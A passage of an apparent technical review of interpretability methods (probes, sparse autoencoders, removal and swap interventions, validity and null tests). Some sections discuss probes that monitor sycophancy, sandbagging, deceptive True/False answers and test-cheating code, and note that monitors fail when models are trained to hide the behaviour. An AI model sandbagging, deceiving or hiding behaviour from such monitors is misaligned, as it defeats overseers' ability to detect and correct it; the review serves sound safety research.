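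Probes for other behaviours also depend on cues in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) studied probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Removing the tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as instructions in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 on unfiltered text. A probe that works only when the text reveals the behaviour adds little to reading the text, and monitors are most needed when the text doesn't reveal it.

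*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10, after the researchers removed the most predictive words. An AUROC that low means the probes still separated the two classes, but with the labels reversed, although the paper treats the drop as a collapse. The reversal supports the view that the probes had not learned intent, but it also suggests that the remaining words, or the way the researchers removed the others, led the probes to the wrong label.

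Subtracting the effect of surface cues introduces its own errors. In *Excess Separability*, Florian Braun (2026) used probes to test whether a model had seen a benchmark during training. He compared the benchmark with similar unseen text and subtracted an estimate of how well surface differences alone separate the two. His only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075. When he re-estimated the correction with different random splits, it varied more than the permuted-label results used for comparison. Including that uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745.

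### Vowels: inputs with a known arrangement

Geometric measures also depend on their inputs. To calculate RSA, CKA or a Procrustes distance, researchers must first choose which inputs to include and how to group them into the items being compared. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, call the result of these choices the condition set. They studied its effect on speech models, where phonetics provides an independent reference. Each vowel has two main resonances, called formants, which place it on a two-dimensional map. Standard signal processing measures the formants from a recording without using the models under study. If a choice of inputs changes the result, researchers can use the map to tell which result is wrong.

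They compared 27 representations with this map in 15 languages. Median RSA scores were 0.90 for pre-trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for spectral features that involve no learning, and 0.50 for untrained networks. So pre-training appears to help slightly compared with the spectral features.

To test how firm that conclusion is, they drew 500 random subsets of each of several sizes from the 28 English vowel categories in their data. For each subset, they calculated the lead of HuBERT, a pre-trained speech model, over a standard set of spectral features.

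| Vowels compared | Average lead | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| All 28 | 0.059 | – |

With five vowels, the average lead was 0.0545, but two randomly chosen subsets gave leads that differed by 0.146 on average. Khaous and Wisniewski's claim that the number of vowels makes no difference is true of the average lead but not of the spread, which depends strongly on that number. If the leads follow a bell curve, about 35% of five-vowel subsets would put the spectral features ahead, compared with fewer than 1% of 20-vowel subsets. A five-vowel study that found the spectral features ahead would be wrong about English vowels as a whole, although it might be right about those five. Using only subsets whose vowels were about as spread out as those of real languages reduced the standard deviation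 of the five-vowel leads only to 0.113.

Other routine decisions favoured some representations over others. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised every score, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest gained 0.03. In Polish, excluding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds reduced the spectral features' lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Reporting each model at its best layer favours models with many layers, and Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this advantage accounts for 46% of the pre-trained models' lead. They found a similar effect in a test with simple computer-generated images. ResNet-50, an image network, scored 0.731 at its best layer, ahead of the raw pixels at 0.693. At the same relative depth as the other models, it scored 0.605, behind the pixels.

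The three measures usually ranked the representations similarly, but their rankings differed more when the comparison became harder. The table gives the correlations between the rankings.

| Measures | All 27 representations | Without untrained networks and the image model | Same 16, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

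Much of the agreement in the first column comes from the easy distinction between trained and untrained networks. All three measures also put the pre-trained models ahead of the spectral features. On a scale from the typical untrained network to a perfect match with the map, their lead was 9.4% for RSA, 8.7% for CKA and 6.7% for Procrustes. The RSA lead differed by 10.7% of the scale between the 25th and 75th percentiles of 14-vowel subsets.

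The choice of vowels therefore affected the size of the lead more than the choice of measure did. For the ranking of the 16 representations in English, the choice of measure mattered more when the vowel sets were large. Rankings from two random sets of 14 vowels correlated at 0.84, while rankings from RSA and Procrustes correlated at 0.64. With only five vowels, the correlation between two sets fell to 0.31, so the choice of vowels mattered more. All the results on subsets come from English, because no other language in the study had enough vowels to sample from.

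Comparisons between languages were less stable than comparisons between models. Changing how RSA measures distance barely altered the ranking of the 27 representations (a correlation of 0.93) but greatly altered the ranking of the 15 languages by average score (0.43). So a claim that a speech model represents one language's vowels better than another's could depend on a setting that papers rarely report.

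## Whether the model uses what a tool finds

A speech model may represent vowels in an arrangement that matches the phonetic map, yet not use that arrangement when it transcribes a word. Researchers can find out only by changing the model's activations, and the result depends on how they change them.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 and $h$ an activation. The three main interventions replace $h$ with

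$$\text{remove: } h-(u\cdot h)\,u\qquad\text{add: } h+\beta u\qquad\text{swap: } h+(u\cdot h_{\text{other}}-u\cdot h)\,u$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the push and $h_{\text{other}}$ is the activation at the same layer for another input. Researchers also remove or swap several directions at once, or swap the whole activation, as Marks and Tegmark did with Chicago and Toronto.

A perfect removal would delete one property and change nothing else. If the output then got worse, the model needed the property at that layer. If the output didn't get worse, the model may still have used the property earlier, or may hold a copy at another token. A perfect addition would show that increasing the property is enough to change the output. This is weaker evidence that the model uses the property, because a model can respond to a change that never occurs in an ordinary run. A perfect swap is the most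 informative of the three, because it gives the property a value from a real input and lets researchers predict the resulting output.

Removal also assumes that zero is a neutral value. Suppose true statements average 6 along a direction, false ones average 2, and a later layer outputs "true" for values above 4. Setting every value to 0 erases the difference, but it also makes the model answer "false" every time.

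### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT's word predictions depend on the grammatical properties that probes find in its last layer. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until the classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer, which predicts the word at each position. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

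BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94% before any removal. These results come from sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
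| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is decodable but not needed. A probe found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.09 with word-prediction accuracy after removal. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy doesn't indicate how important a property is to the model.

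The table only weakly supports such a general conclusion. The six drops in accuracy have exactly the same order as the numbers of directions removed, so the raw drops can't separate a property's importance from the effect of removing more directions. Removing 738 random directions out of BERT's 768 lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing dependencies. If the drop is measured from the random control instead, fine parts of speech matter most (44 points) and dependencies much less (5 points). Probe accuracy and the size of the drop then have a rank correlation of about 0.58. With six properties, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size or one near zero. Phrase boundaries remain a good counterexample to the idea that decodable properties are always used, but six properties are too few to show that probe accuracy and use are unrelated.

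As a further check, Elazar and colleagues restored the removed property by attaching a vector for the correct label to each altered activation and retraining the output layer. Word accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except dependencies, where it reached 73.8%. Removing dependencies had therefore destroyed other information as well.

The kinds of mistakes BERT made are more persuasive than the correlation. When BERT predicted a hidden word, removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered its accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". We would expect such mistakes if the removal left BERT without information about which kind of word belongs in the gap.

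Hiding the word also changed the result for phrase boundaries. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. This information may therefore help BERT a little when the word is hidden, even though BERT doesn't need it when the word is visible.

### Inside a truth probe

*Decodability is Not Causality* splits one truth probe into parts and tests them, rather than removing a whole property. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google chat model, factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Their probe was Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction at layer 20, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

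To break the activations into pieces, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few feature directions out of many, in this case 16,384. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is active, then

$$h\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i\qquad\text{and so}\qquad w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. The researchers ranked the features by the size of $w\cdot d_i$, which measures alignment with the probe. They ranked them again by how sensitive the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" was to a small change in $f_i$.

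The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. These overlaps are small, although chance would produce fewer than one shared feature in the top 100. Across all features, the rank correlation was 0.10.

They then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed. Subtracting 16 features shared by the two rankings changed 13% of answers, and subtracting 54 shared features changed 27%. The figure was 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The model still answered either "True" or "False" every time. When the researchers chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

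The table compares sets of 16 features, averaged over five random seeds:

| How the features were chosen | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe and activation strength | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| Shared by the two rankings | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Sensitivity of the output | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| At random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

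Taking activation strength into account when choosing the probe's top features nearly triples their effect. This is because a feature contributes $f_i(w\cdot d_i)$ to the probe's score $w\cdot h$, so subtracting one that points along the probe's direction but is rarely active changes almost nothing.

The title *Decodability is Not Causality* is therefore stronger than the results. Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found a direction that influences the model. The 16 features that best account for the probe's score, once activation strength is included, flipped almost as many. The paper's claim that the shift in the probe's score runs opposite to the effect on behaviour holds for the shared features and the most aligned ones, but not for the set chosen with activation strength, which moved both the probe's score and the answers the most. In this experiment,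 the probe's weights alone were not a reliable guide to a feature's importance.

In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features by setting them to zero changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Part of the imbalance arises because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800, but "True" answers also flipped at a higher rate (12%, against 4% of "False" answers). Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results don't show that the features carry information about whether a particular statement is true, because removing features that only push every answer towards "True" would produce the same pattern.

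The flip rate also depended on how many shared features the researchers removed. It rose to 31% when they removed 96, then fell to 10% when they removed all 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the opposite way. They chose not to analyse a logistic regression probe, because its most important features depended on the penalty for large weights. Its top 30 features with no penalty hardly overlapped with its top 30 under the strongest penalty they tried.

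These results come from one probe at one layer of one model, decomposed with one SAE. The researchers also tested a second probe, in Qwen3-8B, that detects code that cheats on its tests. There the SAE preserved only 26% of the gap that the probe relies on. Removing the probe's features flipped about a third of its predictions on the SAE's reconstruction but at most 4.5% on the real activations. Someone who tested only the reconstruction would have greatly overestimated how much the probe depends on those features.

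### When decoding and use come apart

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on both images and text use visual representations when they reason about text alone. They report two opposite mismatches between what can be decoded from these models and what the models use.

In Chameleon-7B, which converts images into tokens, they computed the difference between the mean vectors for text and image tokens, then removed this direction while the model answered text-only questions. One task describes a walk in words and asks whether it returns to its starting point. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the walks by 27.6 points, from 42.0%, and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. When they removed directions across the first eight layers, none of 101 random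 directions matched the effect of the text-image direction. However, both tasks have two possible answers, and the model scored below the 50% expected from guessing on each before the intervention. Chameleon may often have failed to give a usable answer, so part of the drop could come from more such failures rather than worse spatial reasoning.

In Chameleon, a probe on the full activations distinguished the walks from the logical expressions with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, but the intervention had a large effect at only a few. Removing the direction at a single layer lowered performance by 21 to 28 points for layers 5 to 7, by at most 6 points for layers 0 to 4, and not at all for layer 20. Zhang and colleagues attribute the perfect probe score to vocabulary, since one task uses words like "left" and the other words like "and". The probe therefore decoded which task the input came from,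 which isn't what the intervention tested. Their result shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which layers matter, but it doesn't show that most layers contain a spatial representation the model doesn't use.

The opposite mismatch appeared in BAGEL, a model with separate routes for understanding and generating images. In the understanding route, a probe that used only the text–image direction distinguished the two tasks with 70% to 74% accuracy at layers 25 to 27, but removing that direction did not harm spatial tasks more than control tasks. The decoding result is also fragile, because the probe was clearly better than random directions only at layer 27. When 16 directions were removed instead of one, performance fell by 32.3 points on the control tasks and 19.7 on the spatial tasks. No tested removal selectively affected spatial reasoning, but the model may still use the information.

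Zhang and colleagues describe a direction in Qwen3-VL-8B that the model uses but that decodes badly. At layer 8, the direction separated the walks from the logical expressions with 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. Removing it at that layer lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points but hardly affected performance on the walks. The poor decoding score and the large effect therefore come from different tasks, which makes the contrast less convincing.

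To measure decoding without help from vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the walks alone. The probes predicted whether each walk ended ahead of or behind its starting point with 83% to 90% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. In Emu3, a probe scored 90.4%, although the model answered only 12% to 18% of the walk questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Emu3 encodes the position but fails to use it. But a score so far below 50% on yes-or-no questions suggests that many answers were unusable. Also, outside Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, the position was easiest to decode at the embedding layer, where a model has done almost no processing, so the probe may have computed the position from the words of the instructions.

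A direction can matter even if it accounts for little of the variation in a layer's activations. The direction that Zhang and colleagues removed at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B accounts for about 0.14% of the activations' squared length once the layer's average is subtracted. A plot of the top two principal components would probably not show it.

Removing a direction may also have no effect because it was the wrong direction. In Chameleon-30B, removing the text–image direction computed from the model's token vectors had no effect. Zhang and colleagues then recomputed the direction from activations on sequences that contained real images. Removing this new direction at the middle layers lowered accuracy on the walks from 57.6% to 24.0% and left accuracy on the logical expressions almost unchanged. If they had tested only the first direction, they would have concluded that the larger model doesn't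 use such a direction.

Whether an effect looks selective depends on the control tasks. For BAGEL's generation route, removing the text–image direction hurt spatial tasks 16.8 points more than logical ones, so the effect looks specific to spatial tasks. But it also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Tests that add a direction often give different results from tests that remove it. At layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, where removing the direction had the large effect on coloured objects, strengthening or adding it changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The researchers suggest that the model already makes full use of the direction, so adding more can't help. In Chameleon-7B, they removed the direction at layer 5 and added it back at layer 6, which regained 8.0 of the 13.2 points lost in that run. Adding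 random directions of the same length regained 6.8 points on average, so the recovery is not evidence that the added direction restored the lost information.

### An arrangement with little apparent use

A tool can also find geometric structure without showing that the model uses it. In 2025 Park and colleagues gave language models long sequences of ordinary words that followed random walks on a hidden graph, such as a grid. Neighbouring words on the grid were unrelated in meaning. As the sequence grew longer, the models' activations for the words increasingly resembled the layout of the graph.

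*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tests whether models can exploit such an arrangement. In one condition, the model continued the sequence immediately. In the other, the prompt included an instruction to predict the next word in the reply, so a few special tokens came between the sequence and the prediction. Models did worse in the instruction condition. Two measures of how well the activations matched the graph differed little between the conditions, and any difference favoured the instruction condition. Longer sequences didn't solve the problem. The paper concludes that representations learned this way are "largely inert".

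The geometry was about equally good in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference in performance. Success in the easier condition doesn't prove that the model used the geometry there either. A model can continue a random walk without using the geometry, by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came after it. In the harder condition, the model may have failed for some reason other than not using the geometry, such as not recognizing that its reply should continue the walk. Removing or swapping the map-like directions while the model continues the sequence would test more directly whether it uses them.

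### How well do interventions work?

Every conclusion about whether a model uses a property assumes that the intervention changed that property and little else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested both parts of that assumption in BERT. Given a sentence such as "The boy with the keys … the door", BERT has to prefer "locks" to "lock". The verb must agree in number with the subject, "boy", not with "keys". A good intervention on the subject's number should therefore leave BERT's representation of the number of "keys" unchanged.

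To check this, Canby and colleagues trained separate validation probes on unaltered activations and applied them after the intervention. Completeness measures how close the validation probe comes to the intended result:

$$C=1-\delta(\hat P,P^*)$$

where $\hat P$ holds the probabilities that the probe gives to singular and plural, $P^*$ holds the intended ones, and $\delta$ is the distance between them. If the aim is to turn a singular subject into a plural one, $P^*$ gives plural a probability of 1. If the aim is to remove number, $P^*$ gives each option one half, and they rescale the distance so that $C$ still runs from 0 to 1. What they call selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's. It measures how little the intervention changes a probe's reading of the other noun. Reliability combines the two as $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either is low.

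The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity of the intervention | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: move the activation to the opposite side of linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: remove directions, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
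| RLACE: remove directions chosen by optimisation | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable at every layer. Gradient methods such as FGSM did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. The results illustrate a trade-off that *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) also describes: a more powerful intervention may change the target more completely but do more collateral damage. If the output then changes, researchers can't tell whether the change to the target or the collateral damage caused it.

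INLP's completeness of 0.33 does not necessarily contradict Elazar and colleagues, who ran INLP until no linear classifier could find the property, because the two results come from different tests. Elazar and colleagues trained new classifiers on the altered activations to check whether any linear information remained. Canby and colleagues used a probe trained only on unaltered activations, so their test measures how such a probe reads the altered ones. This is closer to the position of BERT's own later layers, which were also trained on unaltered activations.

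Canby and colleagues suspect that removal itself is the problem, because AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP and scores far higher. Every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so removing number produces activations that correspond to no real input. The low completeness scores could therefore partly be the validation probe's errors on these activations. But BERT's later layers weren't trained on such activations either, which makes a drop in accuracy after removal hard to interpret.

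Elazar and colleagues found a further sign that linear removal leaves some information behind. When they removed coarse part-of-speech information at any of BERT's first seven layers, new probes at later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Later layers could rebuild the property, either from nonlinear traces or from other information in the sentence.

The methods that scored as more reliable also changed BERT's answers more. AlterRep made it choose the wrong verb nearly every time. Canby and colleagues see this as support for their measure, but this assumes that BERT uses the subject's number, which the interventions are supposed to test. They accept that the results could differ in earlier layers or on other data.

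An intervention can also score well and reveal little about use. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, dispense with the probe and push the activation in whatever direction makes one word more likely than another. At the last layer, the direction that favours "are" over "is" is

$$\nabla_h\big[\text{score}(\text{are})-\text{score}(\text{is})\big]=w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}}$$

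where $w_{\text{are}}$ and $w_{\text{is}}$ are the output vectors for the two words. They report higher reliability than earlier methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. This is a sensible way to control a model. As evidence that the model uses grammatical number it is weak, because a push along $w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}}$ would favour "are" even in a network with no representation of number.

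### Swaps that create their own effect

Swapping seems safer than removing because the new value comes from a real run. A swap along a single direction can nevertheless produce an activation that no real run would. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second coordinate is 0 for every statement, but the network would answer "TRUE" if it were positive. Now swap the direction $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from a true statement into a false one:

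$$\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\sqrt2\,u=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The network now outputs "TRUE", as if the swap had transferred the truth of the statement. But swapping either coordinate alone doesn't change the output, and neither does swapping the whole activation. The direction combines a coordinate that encodes whether the statement is true, but has no effect on the output, with a second coordinate that does affect the output but is unrelated to the statement's truth.

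Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect when swapped are particularly at risk, because the search selects for such combinations. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most researchers would want to accept can also count as illusions under that definition. They attributed the cases seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The arithmetic above shows that a misleading swap is possible, but not how often one occurs in trained networks.

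Giving the search more freedom makes the problem worse. Some researchers test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm by fitting a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. They replace one variable's value with its value from another run, convert the result back into an activation, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any nonlinear function, it can align almost any network with almost any algorithm. The reason is similar to Pimentel and colleagues' argument about a perfect probe. As long as different inputs give different activations, the map can identify the input, run the algorithm itself and select an activation that already leads to the required output. Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect alignment even with language models that had random weights and couldn't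 do the task.

Restricting the map to linear functions removes most of this freedom, but it assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. A linear search for black and white discs in the Othello network could therefore fail even though the network's moves depend on where the discs are.

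## What validating a finding should require

Psychologists had to work out whether a score reflected the person or the test long before anyone probed a neural network. They usually validated a new test by showing that it agreed with another test of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that this isn't enough, because a test can also agree with tests of traits it isn't supposed to measure.

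### Two concepts and two tools

Campbell and Fiske ask for evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with a different method of measuring the same trait. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of other traits, even those that use the same method. Every score reflects both the trait and the method, so separating their effects requires measuring at least two traits with at least two methods.

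One of their examples uses data from 1934, when researchers measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The children had probably rated one another on a general impression, but someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

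The same reasoning works for interpretability tools. Suppose that two tools score the same statements for truth and for positive tone. One is a linear probe trained on labels, and the other is a label-free direction built from paired prompts. These correlations across statements are invented:

| Pair of scores | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Truth by probe, truth by label-free direction | Concept | 0.70 |
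| Tone by probe, tone by label-free direction | Concept | 0.10 |
| Truth by probe, tone by probe | Tool | 0.05 |
| Truth by label-free direction, tone by label-free direction | Tool | 0.60 |
| Truth by probe, tone by label-free direction | Neither | 0.05 |
| Tone by probe, truth by label-free direction | Neither | 0.05 |

The two truth scores correlate more strongly with each other than with any other score in the table. A quirk of one tool couldn't produce that, so truth is a good candidate for something the model itself represents. The label-free tone score looks like an artefact of the method. It barely correlates with the probe's tone score but correlates at 0.60 with the label-free truth score, perhaps because the label-free tool responds to the length of a statement whatever concept it is meant to find. No independent measurement confirms the probe's tone score, so it may be right or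 wrong.

Even the agreement on truth could come from the wording of the statements rather than from anything the model computes about their truth. A classifier that only counts words might agree with both tools as well as they agree with each other, so it would be worth adding as a third.

Tables like this are rare in interpretability. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) used one to check measures of explanation quality, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted the idea to 56 AI benchmarks. *Case Study*, an undated review of probing from a website about the validity of interpretability research, includes such a table for standard probing with every cell empty, because a typical study applies one method to one concept.

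Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested the discriminant side and gives a short proof that accuracy can't stand in for it. Let $T$ be the concept of interest and $N$ some other property, each either 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

$$s_1=T,\qquad s_2=T+\alpha N,\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

With $s_2$, every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative example scores at most $\alpha$. Both scores therefore have a perfect AUROC, but changing $N$ while holding $T$ fixed changes only $s_2$.

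Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, using training data in which opinions of the service and the food matched 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on reviews that people had edited to reverse the opinion of the food but not of the service, and divided the resulting change in the "service" score by the gap between the two service classes. For the nine probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, this ratio ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. Changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score more than halfway to the opposite class.

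The probes also responded fully when the opinion of the service changed, so they would have passed a convergent test. Across four such experiments on two models, the rank correlation between a probe's AUROC and its sensitivity to the other property ranged from −0.61 to 0.38.

The training data caused most of the problem. First-person words are about as common in positive Amazon reviews as in negative ones, but probes trained on a sample that linked them to negative reviews learned the link. After training on balanced samples, the most accurate probes showed little net sensitivity in three of the four experiments. Klein also tried choosing the probe that did best on examples where the concept and the other property disagreed. For service and food, this lowered the sensitivity on Qwen from 0.69 to 0.54 and reduced AUROC by 0.012. Including probes that first remove the food direction among the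 candidates lowered the sensitivity to 0.34, which is still a large error.

### Findings in random networks

A tool's results can also be compared with the results it gives where there is nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

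Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability findings have a similar weakness. Probes, sparse autoencoders, maps of which inputs matter, searches for the components behind a behaviour, and methods that align a network with an algorithm have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper concludes that an explanation is a statistical estimate, so researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against an explicit alternative, such as an untrained network of the same design.

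In the test they propose, researchers run the whole analysis on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ is the score of copy $b$, then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, so the test doesn't need many.

They applied it to three common probing results, using 100 random copies for each. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, probes were significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The third result was about whether activations for place names in Pythia-160M, a small language model, predict latitude and longitude. Here they randomised the layers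 but kept the trained word vectors. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced that to about 38% by the last layer, while trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference in the final layers was significant.

The film-review result is consistent with BERT's activations containing information about sentiment, because random layers also preserve much of the input, including words such as "wonderful". The comparison measures what training added to the information already in the input, so it is relevant to a claim that BERT works out sentiment, but not to a claim that sentiment is decodable. The result is weak evidence that training added nothing, because the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers and the test used only 1,000 reviews.

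Randomising the weights is one of several comparisons, or nulls, and each tests something different. Shuffling the labels shows what the fitting procedure finds by chance. Randomising the layers but keeping the word vectors shows what the trained layers add beyond the word vectors. But no random network can reveal a confound in the inputs. If test questions and ordinary requests use different words, and training makes those words easier to read from the activations, a probe for "evaluation awareness" could score higher on the trained network than on any randomised copy just by detecting those words.

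### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues list four ways an explanation can go wrong. The estimate may be noisy, none of the candidate explanations may fit well, the quantity measured may not be the one in the claim, or several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. They consider the last problem the deepest. A question is identifiable if unlimited data of the permitted kind would single out one answer.

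In one example, a tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. To find which units produce the output, researchers test each candidate by setting the other units to 0. The output stays correct when B is set to 0, which suggests that A explains it, but it also stays correct when A is set to 0, which suggests that B does. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple.

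A different intervention distinguishes between the explanations. If the input is 0 and researchers set A to 1, the network outputs 1. This rules out "B alone", which predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, so only the explanation with both units remains.

In general, let $q$ be a question about the network, such as what it outputs when A is set to 1, let $a(q)$ be the network's real answer, and let $S_e(q)$ be the answer that explanation $e$ predicts. The expected error of the explanation is

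$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(a(q),\,S_e(q))\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the mix of questions that researchers ask and $D$ measures how far the prediction is from the network's real answer. The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error. When redundant parts of a network cause the ambiguity, as in the example, researchers need more varied interventions. When the candidates are too flexible, as with an unrestricted probe, they need to restrict the candidates.

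Two tools can disagree without either being wrong. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes to detect dead ends in mazes, and the probes reached similar accuracy even though their directions were about as different as random vectors. If many directions detect dead ends equally well, accuracy can't determine which one the network uses, and researchers should report all of them. Most of the disagreements described so far had more ordinary causes, such as different inputs, so it makes sense to check for those first.

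How precise a finding must be depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier only requires identifying activations up to an invertible linear map and a shift, because a linear probe can adjust for both. Steering a model requires identifying the right group of directions, and editing its knowledge requires identifying the individual directions.

### Grading claims by the evidence behind them

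Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level covers associations, such as whether a layer's activations predict refusal. If they do, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. The next level covers the effects of interventions, which researchers can claim only for the prompts they tested. A change that restores refusal on those prompts may fail against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

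The highest level concerns counterfactual claims about particular cases, such as what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it answered. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without further supervision. That seems too pessimistic for some of them, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with a chosen change to the activations and check the result. It is hard, however, to know which change alters only one concept, such as the harmfulness of the request.

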